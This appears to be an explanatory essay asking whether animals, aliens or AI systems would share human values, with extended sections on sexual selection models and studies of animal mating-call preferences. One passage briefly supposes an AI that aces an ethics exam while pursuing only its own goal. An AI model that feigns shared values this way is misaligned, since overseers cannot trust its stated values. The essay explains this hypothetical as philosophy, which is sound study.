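# Would other intelligent minds share human preferences, aesthetics and social values?

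## What does it mean for another mind to share our values?

Philosophers and biologists have long asked whether other intelligent minds would share human likes and dislikes, our sense of beauty, and our convictions about how to treat one another. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask this too. The other minds are animals, AI systems, and intelligent aliens, though nobody has yet found any aliens. People can easily assume the answer is yes without noticing, and many films feature aliens that admire human courage or robots that long to fall in love. Attributing human traits to nonhumans is called anthropomorphism, and it is not always a mistake. For example, a dog that greets its owner at the door probably does feel something like affection. Much of the disagreement arises because the phrase "share our values" covers several different things.

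### Preferences and values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". So "Ann prefers tea to coffee" is a claim about Ann, not about tea. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the mental part and defining preferences by choices alone, though most economists never went that far. His proposal is attractive for studying minds that cannot speak, or that speak fluently but may not act as they say. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from choices whose consequences the chooser has to live with, rather than from what the chooser says.

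A value is broader and more lasting than a particular preference. It is something a mind wants, or a standard it holds to, across many situations. Someone who values honesty, for example, will prefer true statements to false ones in thousands of particular cases. Social values are values about how to treat others, such as fairness, loyalty, honesty and kindness. An aesthetic preference is a disposition to find some sights, sounds or ideas more pleasing or beautiful than others. There is no obvious reason why a mind that shares our social values should also share our aesthetic preferences, or the reverse. For example, another species could treat humans fairly but find human faces repulsive.

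People also want some things for their own sake and other things only as a means. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the case of someone whose sister has pneumonia. He wants her to live, and he wants to give her penicillin, and English uses the same verb for both. But if he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her. Her survival is a terminal value, which he wants for its own sake. The penicillin has instrumental value, because he wants it only for what it leads to. A small model makes the difference exact. A decision-maker assigns a utility U to each outcome and a probability P to each outcome given each action, then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

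EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. If penicillin gives a 90% chance of survival and doing nothing gives 30%, the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The utility function U includes survival, the terminal value, but not penicillin. Penicillin is valued only because it makes survival more likely, so its value changes when beliefs about how well it works change.

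Two minds can easily share instrumental values without sharing terminal ones. An alien with no terminal value in common with any human might still want energy, tools and allies, since those help with most projects. If it sought allies, that would be weak evidence that it values friendship for its own sake. Real minds don't divide neatly into instrumental and terminal values, and people often cannot tell which of their own values are terminal, so guesses about another mind's values also call for caution.

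### Understanding a value and caring about it

An intelligent mind could understand a human value completely without caring about it. *Orthogonality*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses humour as an example. Good jokes have some complicated property that human brains detect. An alien could learn to detect it well enough to predict which jokes will get a laugh, without sharing the delight humans take in them. Likewise, an AI whose every action aimed at making tiny titanium cubes could do very well on a written ethics exam and still pursue only cubes. The example illustrates the orthogonality thesis, the disputed claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The distinction between understanding a value and caring about it doesn't depend on the thesis, because even a philosopher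 who thinks that fully understanding goodness always brings caring with it is talking about two different things.

If Anyone Builds It's *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that empathy may have grown out of the need to predict other people. Ancestral humans had similar brains, so they could predict a neighbour by imagining themselves in the neighbour's situation. In doing so they came to feel some of what they imagined, as when someone winces at seeing a rock land on another person's toe. If this is right, understanding and caring developed together in humans because they use the same mental machinery, which may be why people find it hard to picture one without the other. A mind with no toes and no pain would have to learn about stubbed toes from the outside, and it could become excellent at predicting human reactions without ever wincing itself. This account is conjectural and oversimplified,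 but it explains why human experience is a poor guide to how closely understanding and caring must be linked.

### Four levels of sharing

Friendship is a good test case, because the question "do they have friendship?" turns out to be several questions at once.

*The Alliance Hypothesis for Human Friendship* (DeScioli and Kurzban, 2009) proposes that friendship serves partly to gather supporters before they are needed, since the number of supporters on each side usually settles human quarrels. In an earlier experiment, pairs of people worked on a joint task for a reward they would divide. Strangers typically used pens of different colours, which recorded who had done what, but friends generally didn't. This fits poorly with an older view that friends are trading partners who swap favours. If friends are instead allies, people should rank their friends by how highly those friends rank them.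 DeScioli and Kurzban asked 54 students about ten friends each and found this pattern. A rise of one standard deviation in where students believed they stood with a friend multiplied the odds of ranking that friend higher by about 5.4. The relationship stayed strong after controls for similarity, familiarity and benefits received. However, the study measured only what students believed, and people who are fond of a friend may simply assume that the fondness is mutual. Keeping allies is a plausible function of friendship, but probably not the only one.

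People make friends because they feel affection, and hardly anyone calculates the benefits. *Social interdependencies* (van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart, 2026) distinguishes the evolved function of a social bond from the mechanism that serves it, which can work without the animal knowing the function. On their account, the mechanism began in parental care. Hormones that tie parents to their young, especially oxytocin, later came to support bonds between adults as well. In wild chimpanzees, grooming raises oxytocin in the urine only when the partners are bonded, however short the session and whichever of them does the grooming.

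Affection also depends on particular triggers. For monkeys and apes, touch seems to matter a great deal. Drawing on a review of reciprocity studies, van Schaik and colleagues report that primates returned help in around 73% of studies that involved grooming, against 38% of those that used token exchanges, though with so few studies the difference could be chance (p = 0.17). Humans also bond through activities that seem unique to the species. Wolf and Tomasello (2023), in *A Shared Intentionality Account of Uniquely Human Social Bonding*, give the examples of walking together and having a conversation, in which two people share an experience of some third thing. An alien might feel the same warmth in response to a different trigger, such as humming at a certain pitch.

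The range of beings that the feeling covers can also differ, even between closely related species. Male chimpanzees from different communities meet only as enemies, according to *Strategic intergroup alliances increase access to a contested resource*. Bonobos often greet other groups with friendly sexual contact, and *Inter-group alliance dynamics in Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins* notes that they even form coalitions with members of other groups. Human foragers exchanged obsidian with other groups and shared food with them in famines. Some people now believe that every creature that can suffer deserves kindness.

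Another mind can have something that serves the same function as a human value but is otherwise unlike it. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines aliens that became good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. They might have evolved an exact sense of kinship, in which one neighbour shares 50 percent of their origins and another 12.5 percent, and they might make all their other alliances by explicit agreement. Human ancestors, on this view, needed allies before they were clever enough to reason about alliances, so evolution relied on emotion instead, and friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into a general goodwill. The aliens keep allies as well as humans do, but without affection. Their loyalty depends on pedigree or contract rather than good company and extends no further, so an astronaut who saw them defend one another would be seriously mistaken to expect a warm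 welcome.

### Dispositions that nobody specified

Natural selection happens whenever individuals vary, offspring inherit some of that variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Dispositions that helped ancestors reproduce then become common, without a goal being specified anywhere. People who liked sugar and fat ate better when calories were scarce and left more descendants, so people today like sugar and fat. Because the liking is for the taste itself and makes no reference to calories or reproduction, it persists now that ice cream offers more sugar, fat and salt than anything ancestral humans could find, even though following it often does harm. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the site Read the Sequences, takes its title phrase from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology. The phrase means that organisms carry out the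 habits selection left them with rather than working out what would spread their genes.

Machine learning can also produce dispositions that nobody specified. A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Training first adjusts those numbers repeatedly so that the model predicts the next piece of human text more accurately. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which adjusts the numbers towards answers that earn a higher score, or reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers with those words higher than answers without them. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only to the Nerdy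 setting, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate outside it, and goblin-filled text then turned up among the training examples for a later model. A verbal tic is far from a taste, let alone a value, but no engineer asked for this one, and OpenAI had to investigate to find its source.

### Three routes to similarity

When two minds share a value, what the match is evidence for depends on how it arose. In common descent, both minds inherited the value from a shared ancestor. In convergence, separate minds or lineages arrived at it because the same pressures acted on them. In copying, one mind learned it from the other.

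Chimpanzees could share our values by any of these routes, and common descent explains most of what they share with us. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* describes the oxytocin system as ancient and highly conserved in mammals, and as active when chimpanzees share food or make up after a fight. Because chimpanzees and humans inherited this system from a common ancestor, a chimpanzee's attachment to its friends is poor evidence about whether a creature from another planet would form similar attachments.

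Dolphins look more promising. *Cooperative partner choice in multi-level male dolphin alliances* reports that male bottlenose dolphins belonged to alliances of 4 to 14, within which two or three males worked together to keep a female to themselves. Bonds formed in adolescence predicted who would be allies in adulthood, and kinship made no difference. The last common ancestor of dolphins and apes lived long before either group formed such alliances, so the resemblance looks like convergent evolution. But dolphins and apes are both mammals and presumably inherited the same hormones, so the alliances may have evolved separately while the feeling behind them came from a common ancestor. Dolphins would then be decent evidence that other lineages evolve alliances, but much weaker evidence that they evolve affection.

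Aliens would have no ancestor in common with humans, unless life has travelled between planets, and before contact they would have had no chance to copy our values, so any values we shared would have to come from convergence. It is reasonable to hope for this because selection would operate on any planet with heredity, variation and unequal reproductive success, but it depends on the aliens' ancestors having faced problems similar to ours and solved them in similar ways.

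A language model has ample opportunity to copy human values. The AI researcher Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, distinguishes innate drives, such as hunger and the avoidance of pain, from abstract values such as duty and justice, which each human generation has to learn from its culture. The abstract values appear throughout the written record, so a model trained on it will pick them up. Copying should therefore work better for justice than for hunger, though a model could learn to understand justice without caring about it. Convergence is also possible, for instance if training rewards cooperation with other agents, but it would be very hard to distinguish from copying in a system trained on so much human text.

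An AI that has never seen human data and learns only by playing games against copies of itself might pick up some human values from its designers' choice of tasks and rewards. It could acquire any others only through convergence. It might come under pressure to cooperate if it played among many agents of similar strength, but it is hard to see what would push an AI that solves puzzles alone towards friendship.

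### The strong claim, the weak claim and the denial of both

The strong claim is that any intelligent mind must share our values. Because this is a claim about necessity, a single possible counterexample refutes it, even if no such mind exists.

The weak claim is that many intelligent minds would share some of our values. Millidge defends a version of it. Affection helps animals keep partners, play and curiosity help them explore, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Many mammals have something like all of these, and Millidge thinks a society of AIs might develop similar values under similar pressures. Almost any two minds will want some of the same means, so the weak claim can easily become trivial. To make it interesting, we have to specify which minds, which values and at which level.

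Someone who denies both claims holds that human values are contingent, which means they depend on accidents of history and could easily have been different. A mind that neither descended from our ancestors nor learned from us would then share any of our terminal values only by luck.

Few writers hold any of these positions in a pure form. If Anyone Builds It comes close to the denial about AI, yet it allows that love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species. It is more pessimistic about how many species would care about outsiders like humans, and its stated reaction to learning that only 1 percent of alien species did would be "saddened, not shocked." Millidge grants that minds with enough computing power might work out each time whether cooperation benefits them, and never need values in the human sense. Those minds would closely resemble the calculating aliens. Both sides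 accept that creatures who live among equals could form alliances, but they disagree about how often anything like affection would accompany those alliances and whom it would cover.

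## Would an alien find a human being attractive?

The case against shared preferences is easiest to make with sexual attraction, and writers have been making it since the eighteenth century. In the entry on beauty in Voltaire's *Philosophical Dictionary* (translated by H. I. Woolf, 1924), a toad says that beauty is his toad wife, with her great round eyes, flat mouth, yellow belly and brown back, while the devil prefers horns, four claws and a tail.

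Voltaire thought that human taste varied in much the same way, and argued this partly with a crude racial caricature. He also tells of a philosopher who called a French tragedy beautiful, then watched an English audience yawn through a perfect translation of it. But Voltaire says that everyone admires a man who gives his life for a friend, and he cites an Algonquin, a Frenchman and a Chinese man as examples. He concludes that beauty that strikes the senses is often uncertain, while beauty that speaks to the heart is not. All his examples of people who recognize moral beauty are human, so the entry gives no reason to think that a toad would agree with them.

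In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James asked why a hen puts up with the tedium of sitting on eggs. He compared her to people, who lie on soft beds rather than hard floors and sit round the stove on a cold day because it feels natural, without first working out that it is useful. A man who is asked why he wants more of a tasty dinner will probably laugh at the question. James supposed that a broody hen feels the same way about a nestful of eggs, and would find it monstrous that any creature could fail to see it as an "utterly fascinating and precious and never-to-be-too-much-sat-upon object".

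James also reasoned from the human case, but only to infer that every creature finds some things self-evidently worth wanting. He allowed that these things differ between creatures. Even his inference is a guess, since nobody knows what sitting on eggs is like for a hen.

The best-known modern example comes from pulp science fiction. *Mind Projection Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky first published in March 2008, describes old magazine covers on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The monsters never seem to go after men in torn shirts. Yudkowsky thinks the artists found the woman sexy and assumed, without any theory of alien desire, that the monster would too. He calls this the mind projection fallacy, the physicist E. T. Jaynes's term for mistaking a feature of one's own mind for a property of the thing one is looking at. Jaynes was mainly concerned with probability.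 For example, if a coin has already landed under a cup, the 50% chance of heads describes what the guesser knows rather than a property of the coin.

### One argument or two

The reasoning against the amorous monster goes like this:

1. Attractiveness feels like a property of the person seen, much like height.
2. In fact it depends on the admirer as well, because the same person can leave one observer smitten and another cold.
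3. Animals respond to possible mates as they do because those responses led their ancestors to partners with whom they could have young.
4. An alien's ancestors never had to choose among humans.
5. So nothing in the alien's history would have tuned its desires to human features, and if it did desire a human, that would be a coincidence.

Writing attractiveness as a mathematical function makes the role of the admirer explicit. A function takes one or more inputs, called arguments, and returns a value. Read the Sequences' *2-Place and 1-Place Words* contrasts two ways of setting this up:

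Attractiveness(admired) = a number

Attractiveness(admirer, admired) = a number

Suppose a man's score for a certain woman is 5 and his score for Voltaire's toad wife is 0.01. (The numbers are invented.) If the function has one argument, those are simply the scores of the woman and the toad. Voltaire's toad should then leave his wife for the woman, unless there is something wrong with his eyesight. If the function has two arguments, there are four numbers to fill in:

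| Admirer | Woman | Female toad |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 5 | 0.01 |
| Male toad | 0.01 | 5 |

We can't work out the bottom row from the top row. The male toad isn't mistaken about women, so a closer look wouldn't change his mind. In Yudkowsky's version, an artist called Fred rates the woman at 5, while a monster called Bloogah rates her at 0.01 and a slime mould at 3.

Attractiveness is still real. If we fix the admirer as Fred, the function has only one argument left, and it is a fact that the woman scores 5 on it. Programmers call this "currying". An alien scientist who had studied Fred closely could calculate the same 5 without feeling any attraction. Fred goes wrong only when he forgets that the function is his own and expects Bloogah to use it too.

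### Why species disagree about mates

In this notation, each species can have its own row of numbers, but the rows could also be identical. They differ because of biology, and biologists have several explanations for the difference.

One reason mating preferences differ between species is that animals need to find their own kind. Courting or mating with the wrong species can waste time, energy, nutrients, and eggs or sperm, as *Morphological variation and reproductive isolation in the Hetaerina americana species complex*, a study of damselflies, points out. The risk is greatest between close relatives that live side by side, so selection can drive their signals apart. *Computer modeling of spatial dynamics and primary genetic divergence* gives the example of two frogs, *Microhyla carolinensis* and *M. olivacea*, whose mating calls differ greatly where their ranges overlap but not elsewhere.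 Winters and Higham (2022), in *Simulated evolution of mating signal diversification in a primate radiation*, modelled the colourful faces of guenons, a group of African monkeys. In the model, distinctive faces evolved when populations diverged in isolation, met again, and then preferred mates of their own kind, but only under strong selection against hybrids. In cases like these, a mating preference is useful partly because closely related neighbours don't share it.

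Species recognition does not obviously explain the peacock's tail, which seems far larger than a peahen would need to tell a peacock from a pheasant. The statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher proposed another process, now called runaway selection, in 1915 and developed it in 1930. Suppose some females happen to prefer longer tails, and offspring can inherit both tail length and the preference. These females mate with long-tailed males, so their offspring tend to inherit genes for both. Long-tailed males then win more mates, which spreads the genes for long tails and, with them, the genes for the preference. The stronger preference gives long tails an even bigger advantage, and the cycle repeats. A long tail does not have to be useful for this to happen, and if the first females had happened to like blue feet, the same process could have exaggerated those instead.

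### A line of possible tastes

Mead and Arnold (2004) recount in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* that theorists could not confirm Fisher's verbal argument until Russell Lande put it into equations in 1981. Mark Kirkpatrick reached a similar result in 1982 with a different kind of genetic model, according to *Geography, assortative mating, and the effects of sexual selection on speciation*. Both found that a preference and an ornament can settle at any point along a line of combinations.

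To see why, let z be the average size of the male ornament, say a tail, and let y be the size that females like best on average. Males survive best with a tail of size θ. Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection*, use a version of Lande's model in which the overall selection on tails, β, rearranges to:

β = (y − z)/ν² + (θ − z)/ω²

The first term is the pull of female taste and the second is the pull of survival. A large ν² means females tolerate tails far from their ideal, and a large ω² means tails far from the best one for survival reduce survival only slightly. In each generation, the average tail changes by ½Gβ and the average taste by ½Bβ, where G is the heritable variation in tails and B measures how closely the genes for tail and taste are associated. The factor of ½ appears because selection acts only on males. A female's taste doesn't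 affect her own fitness, so average taste changes only because its genes tend to be inherited with those for tails.

Suppose ν² is 5, ω² is 50 and θ is 0, with everything measured in standard deviations from the tail that is best for survival. The two pulls then cancel whenever y = 1.1z. A population with a tail of 0 and a taste for 0 will not change. Neither will one with a tail of 10 and a taste for 11, because taste pulls the tail up by (11 − 10)/5 = 0.2 and survival pulls it down by 10/50 = 0.2. A tail of 20 and a taste for 22 also balance.

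Where a population ends up depends on where it started. Suppose G is 0.6 and B is 0.42, and the population starts with a tail of 0 and a taste for 4. In the first generation β is 0.8, so the tail grows by 0.24 and the taste by 0.168. Taste rises by only 0.7 for each unit of tail, and it would need to rise by 1.1 to stay ahead. The tail therefore catches up, and the population stops changing at a tail of 10 and a taste for 11. If the females had started with a taste for 8, it would have stopped at 20 and 22. With more heritable variation in taste and a B of 0.72, taste would rise by 1.2 for each unit of tail, so the tail would never catch up and selection would grow stronger every generation. This is the runaway in its strict sense, and in a real species something would have to stop it eventually. Mead and Arnold suspect that the stable case is more common in nature, since it needs less extreme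 genetic values.

Even in the stable case, chance can move a population along the line, because no force there pushes it back. Lande and Arnold (1985) call evolution along the line "indeterminate". Uyeda and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of populations with the stable values above and an effective size of 1,000, which means that chance affected them roughly as it would 1,000 breeding animals. Both populations in each pair began with the same tails and the same tastes. The researchers counted a pair as substantially isolated when a meeting between the two populations was less than about a fifth as likely to end in mating as a meeting within one of them. By this measure, 9.1% of pairs were substantially isolated by generation 2,000 and 44.5% by generation 10,000. Many populations came to disagree about what was attractive even though they had the same ancestors and faced the same selection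 pressures. An alien would have a different ancestry and probably different pressures too.

The model's weakness is its assumption that choosing a mate has no disadvantage for females. If being choosy does have a disadvantage, such as a greater risk from predators, the line can shrink to a single point, sometimes one with no preference and no exaggerated ornament. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* notes that even small disadvantages can undo the runaway. It also suggests that ornaments could offset them by helping an animal pick out a possible mate from everything else around it. Uyeda and colleagues found that in finite populations a small enough disadvantage leaves a long, narrow cloud of outcomes, with average ornaments that can still differ by nearly six standard deviations. The basic model also assumes that males don't help raise the young, which poorly describes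 many human fathers, though Mead and Arnold list a later model of monogamous birds that also produces a line.

Experiments partly support the idea. When researchers bred guppies and stalk-eyed flies for particular male ornaments, female preferences also changed within a few generations. Roff (2025), in *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, found a less clear result in crickets. One set of females mated with males they preferred, strongly favouring those that spent more time calling. But calling time stayed the same over the experiment, while volume, chirp rate and other parts of the song changed. The conditions Fisher described exist in real animals, but it is hard to predict which ornament will change.

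Many biologists think that ornaments also advertise good genes. Even if this effect were large, it would do little to make a healthy human attractive to an alien, because the alien would have a taste for signs of health in its own species. Smooth skin might be a sign of serious illness in a species that normally has scales. Mead and Arnold think the good-genes effect is probably small, though they call the issue unsettled, and they expect it to work alongside Fisher's process rather than replace it.

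### How far the argument reaches

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay replied that he had misread the covers. They argued that the artists drew attractive women because human readers would worry about them much more than about a cow, and that the monster might only want a meal or a slave. This is probably right about a lot of covers, and Yudkowsky offers no evidence of what the artists were thinking, although in some stories, such as *King Kong*, the monster is clearly infatuated with the woman. But the reply weakens only his example, because whether an alien would desire a human doesn't depend on why an artist painted the scene.

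Another reader pointed out that some people are aroused by half-human figures, or by much stranger ones. Animals also sometimes court other species, most often ones that resemble their own. So an alien could find a human attractive if some human feature happened to trigger its mating instincts. The argument makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

Mate choice is a poor guide to preferences in general. It is among the most species-specific preferences that animals have, for reasons that don't apply to most other tastes. A bird that shares another species' taste in mates may waste a breeding season on hybrids, while one that shares its taste in fruit will at worst face more competition for food. We could therefore infer very little from an alien's indifference to human bodies about whether it would enjoy our music or keep its promises.

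Even within mate choice, some preferences are less arbitrary than others. Gray (2026), in *Intraspecific variation in animal mating signals*, analysed the songs of 39 kinds of North American field cricket, using five males of each. Females use the pitch and pulse rate of a song to recognise their own species, and they respond best to a particular value of each. Other features, such as the number of pulses in a chirp, serve to persuade, and females generally prefer higher values of these. Gray expects the recognition features to change in arbitrary directions as species split, while the persuasive ones may keep their appeal across related species. But a female has to recognise the song before the persuasion can work, so a very energetic male of the wrong species will probably fail to attract her, even if females of both species prefer vigorous singing.

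Voltaire's toad also conflates beauty with sexual desire when he is asked about beauty and describes his wife. People can easily separate the two. Humans admire the peacock's tail, as Darwin noticed, without wanting to mate with the peacock, so a mind that felt no desire for humans might still find some of them nice to look at. James's examples similarly include both a preference specific to one kind of animal and one that is more widely shared. Few creatures other than birds would want to sit on a nest of eggs for three weeks, but many cats like to sit by a warm stove, as people do.

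## Do other animals share any human tastes?

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that birds are the most aesthetic animals apart from humans and that "they have nearly the same taste for the beautiful as we have." He pointed out that people enjoy birdsong, and that women decorate their heads with plumes and wear gems hardly brighter than the bare skin and wattles of some birds. These examples are evidence that humans like what birds like, but none shows a bird enjoying something that humans made. Darwin inferred that female birds care about male displays partly from the effort males put into them, which he argued would be wasted on an indifferent audience.

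Darwin also thought that tastes differ a great deal. In the chapter on the moral sense in *The Descent of Man*, he says that various animals have some sense of beauty "though they admire widely-different objects". In *The Origin of Species* he goes further and says that the sense of beauty depends on the nature of the mind, regardless of the object's real qualities. Voltaire makes a similar point with his example of the toad.

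Darwin's two views are compatible if the overlap is partial, and he seems to have been unsure how large it is. Darwin Online, which compares the editions of the *Origin*, shows that in 1866 and 1869 he inferred a "similar" taste for colours and musical sounds across much of the animal kingdom, then changed this to "nearly similar" in 1872. It also shows that in 1872 he added an acknowledgement that nobody knows how certain colours, sounds and forms first came to please humans or animals.

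### Mating calls in an online game

*Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals* (James, Woolley and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measurement of the overlap for sounds. It uses 110 pairs of mating sounds from 16 species: seven frogs and toads, four songbirds, three insects and two mammals. Both sounds in a pair came from the same species, and earlier experiments had established which one that species prefers. With frogs, for example, researchers play the two calls through different loudspeakers and see which one a female hops towards. The animals' preferences ranged in strength from 55% to 93%.

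The researchers then put the pairs into an online game. In each round, a player heard two sounds and chose the one they "liked more". In total, 4,196 people made 48,567 choices. A player choosing at random would agree with the animals half the time.

| Pairs counted | How often people agreed with the animals | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 54.0% | 0.05 |
| Animals preferred one sound by at least 2 to 1 | 56.4% | 0.02 |
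| Animals preferred one sound by at least 3 to 1 | 59.5% | below 0.01 |

When the animals had a reasonably clear favourite in a pair, people agreed with them about 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. James and colleagues call the effect "relatively subtle". It grows as the animals' preferences get stronger, as one would expect if people and animals were responding to the same thing.

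The paper's confidence interval for the middle figure is 55.8% to 57.0%, which looks very precise. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no shared leaning, is much less impressive. This is probably because tens of thousands of choices give a precise average for these particular recordings, but the number of recordings is modest and people's reactions to them varied a lot, so another hundred pairs could give a noticeably different result.

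The raw percentage also understates the overlap, because people are inconsistent. When players heard the same pair twice, they made the same choice only 63% of the time. Suppose a player leans 3 to 1 towards one sound in every pair. Two hearings will then produce the same choice with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, close to the observed figure. If that player's favourite were always the animals' favourite, agreement would be 75%, and if it never were, 25%. To get 56.4%, the favourites have to match in about 63% of pairs:

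0.63 × 75% + 0.37 × 25% ≈ 56.5%

This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that everyone's preference is equally strong in every pair, which is certainly false. But it suggests that human and animal tastes do overlap, though in more than a third of cases the human favourite was the sound the animals liked less.

People also answered 51 milliseconds faster when they chose the animals' favourite, on decisions that took about a second. Musicians and birders agreed with the animals no more than anyone else. People who spent more time listening to music agreed slightly more, perhaps because they listen more carefully. Nobody predicted this result, and it needs replicating.

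### Trills, low notes and the zebra finch

James and colleagues looked for features of calls that both people and animals preferred. Both liked adornments, which are extra trills, clicks and chucks added to a basic call. People and Pacific field crickets both preferred the crickets' ordinary chirps to a "purr" that some males have evolved recently. People and frogs both preferred the lower-pitched call in three pairs of frog calls whose pitch researchers had altered.

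I would not read much into the low notes.

Across the whole set, people tended to like lower-pitched sounds and the other animals didn't, so people may have agreed with the frogs only because they would have picked the deeper call anyway. No single acoustic feature predicted both human and animal choices. The animals tended to prefer brighter and shorter sounds. People showed no significant agreement with the animals when calls differed in rate or in how their loudness wavered.

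People reliably disagreed with female zebra finches about which songs were better. A young male zebra finch normally learns his song from an adult, and females prefer learned songs, but people preferred the songs of males that had grown up without a tutor. A female may be able to learn something about a singer's upbringing from his song, but a human listener has no use for that information and presumably doesn't hear it. The gelada, a monkey from Ethiopia and the closest relative of humans in the study, was another poor match, according to Scientific American's *What animal are you?*

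When a female frog hops towards a loudspeaker, she more or less reveals a preference, since in the wild she would mate with whatever she found there. A human player who clicks on a purple bird, however, has nothing at stake. The bioacoustics researcher David Reby, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that an animal may favour a call because it makes the caller sound bigger or stronger, and that people are probably not making the same judgment. Animals and people could therefore choose the same sound for unrelated reasons.

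The design also left out the preferences on which species differ most, because both sounds in each pair came from the same species. Players never chose between a frog and a finch, for example. The game therefore tested something like the persuasive features that Gray found in cricket songs, but not the recognition features.

Samuel Mehr, the senior author, sees "some universals across species in the appreciation of sound" in the results, according to the University of Auckland's *Humans, animals like same mating calls, backing 'Darwin's hunch'* (2026). That is a broad conclusion to draw from 16 species that biologists had already found worth studying. The biologist Tamra Mendelson was more cautious, telling Rott (2026), in *Humans and animals find the same sounds 'beautiful'*, that humans and other animals like similar things in some cases but not in many others. McGill University reports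 that the team plans to test more species and to add clicks and trills directly to recordings, which should show whether the adornments themselves make the calls more attractive.

If Darwin was right, animals should like some of what humans make, but the evidence for this is thin. Much human music relies on consonance, the smooth effect of two notes whose frequencies form a simple ratio such as 3:2. *Is consonance attractive to budgerigars?* found no sign that it is, and reports that consonant intervals in a mating call made no difference to female túngara frogs. An early study found that albino rats preferred consonance, but brown rats in a later study learned to tell particular chords apart without generalising to new ones. However, *Chicks produce consonant, sometimes jazzy, sounds* cites evidence that some birds that don't sing prefer consonant sounds from very early in life. The evidence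 on rhythm is also unclear. In *Female Budgerigars Attend Equally to Rhythmic Beat or Repetition*, the birds chose two kinds of rhythmic pattern over silence but didn't prefer either kind to the other, whereas humans gave priority to patterns that combined a beat with repetition.

### The chickens and the students

One experiment seems to show that chickens share a human taste in human faces. In *Chickens prefer beautiful humans*, Ghirlanda, Jansson and Enquist (2002) trained some chickens to react to an average woman's face but not to an average man's, and others the reverse. They then showed the birds other faces, and the birds' reactions corresponded to the sexual preferences of a group of university students. The researchers concluded that human preferences for faces come from general properties of nervous systems rather than from adaptations specific to faces.

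Peak shift is one property that could do this. When an animal learns to respond to one thing and not to a similar one, it often responds most strongly to something more extreme than the thing it was trained on. A toy model shows why. Put the average man at −1 and the average woman at +1 on a line, and let x be the position of any face. Suppose a bird learns an attraction centred on the rewarded woman's face and an equal reluctance centred on the man's, both of which fade with distance:

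response(x) = e^(−(x − 1)²/8) − e^(−(x + 1)²/8)

The rewarded woman's face scores 0.39. An exaggeratedly feminine face at +2 scores 0.56 because it is still fairly close to the rewarded face and much further from the unrewarded one. At +3 the score drops to 0.47. Nobody taught the chicken to like the face at +2, and none of its ancestors gained anything by liking it. If people learn to tell women from men in a similar way, they might find exaggerated faces attractive for the same reason.

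Only a handful of birds took part, so the close match could be partly due to chance. Even if the match holds up, training taught the chickens which faces to favor, and there is no reason to think they would have cared without it. The result also doesn't rule out adaptations specific to faces in humans, since two different mechanisms can rank the same faces in the same order. It does show that a brain that didn't evolve to judge human beauty can reproduce some of the human pattern of preferences once it has been taught the right distinction.

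### One frog and three audiences

The túngara frog of Central America is the best-studied case of a sound that appeals to several species, and James and colleagues' study grew partly out of work on it. A male attracts females with a "whine" that lasts about a third of a second and falls from roughly 1,000 to 400 hertz. He can then add one to seven "chucks", which *Development of Communication Behaviour* describes as bursts of about 30 milliseconds with most of their energy above 1,500 hertz. A female can recognise her species from the whine alone, but given the choice, she picks a whine with a chuck about 84% of the time.

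Frogs have two hearing organs in the inner ear, tuned to different frequencies. According to one account, summarised in a University of Maryland document, a whine alone stimulates only one of them, while a whine with chucks stimulates both and so has more effect on the female. This is an example of sensory bias, a preference that comes from how an animal's senses and brain already work, rather than from any benefit of choosing that signal. Males whose calls happen to fit the bias win more mates. In runaway selection, by contrast, the preference and the ornament evolve together.

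Michael Ryan and three colleagues offered evidence for this in a 1990 paper, which Ryan later discussed with Sridhar (*Revisiting Ryan et al. 1990*, 2017). The organ that responds to chucks is most sensitive to a pitch slightly below that of the average chuck, which explains why females favour the deeper chucks of larger males. A related species has the same tuning, though its males don't chuck. The researchers inferred that the tuning came first and that males later evolved the chuck to exploit it.

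Sensory bias may well be common in nature, but its most famous example is now in dispute. Ron (2008), in *The evolution of female mate choice for complex calls in túngara frogs*, reconstructed the family tree and found that both the chuck and the preference for it had appeared several times among close relatives. He found no support for the proposed order in which they evolved. His experiments also showed that a call which stimulates the ear more does not always attract more females, so some of the preference must depend on how the brain processes the signal.

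Like female túngara frogs, fringe-lipped bats and tiny midges find male túngara frogs by their calls. The bats eat the frogs, and the midges drink their blood. In earlier experiments, both bats and midges preferred calls with chucks. *Research team finds species share perceptual capabilities that affect how communication evolves* (2011) describes a test of whether frogs and bats also compare calls according to Weber's law, under which comparisons depend on the ratio between two quantities rather than the difference. Going from one chuck to two doubles the number, but going from five to six adds only a fifth and is much harder to notice. The ratio of chucks between two males explained 84% of the variation in females' choices and 74% of the variation in bats'. The University of Texas at Austin's *Females can place limits on evolution of attractive features in males* (2011) explains that females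 stop telling males apart as calls become more elaborate, so extra chucks eventually help a male very little.

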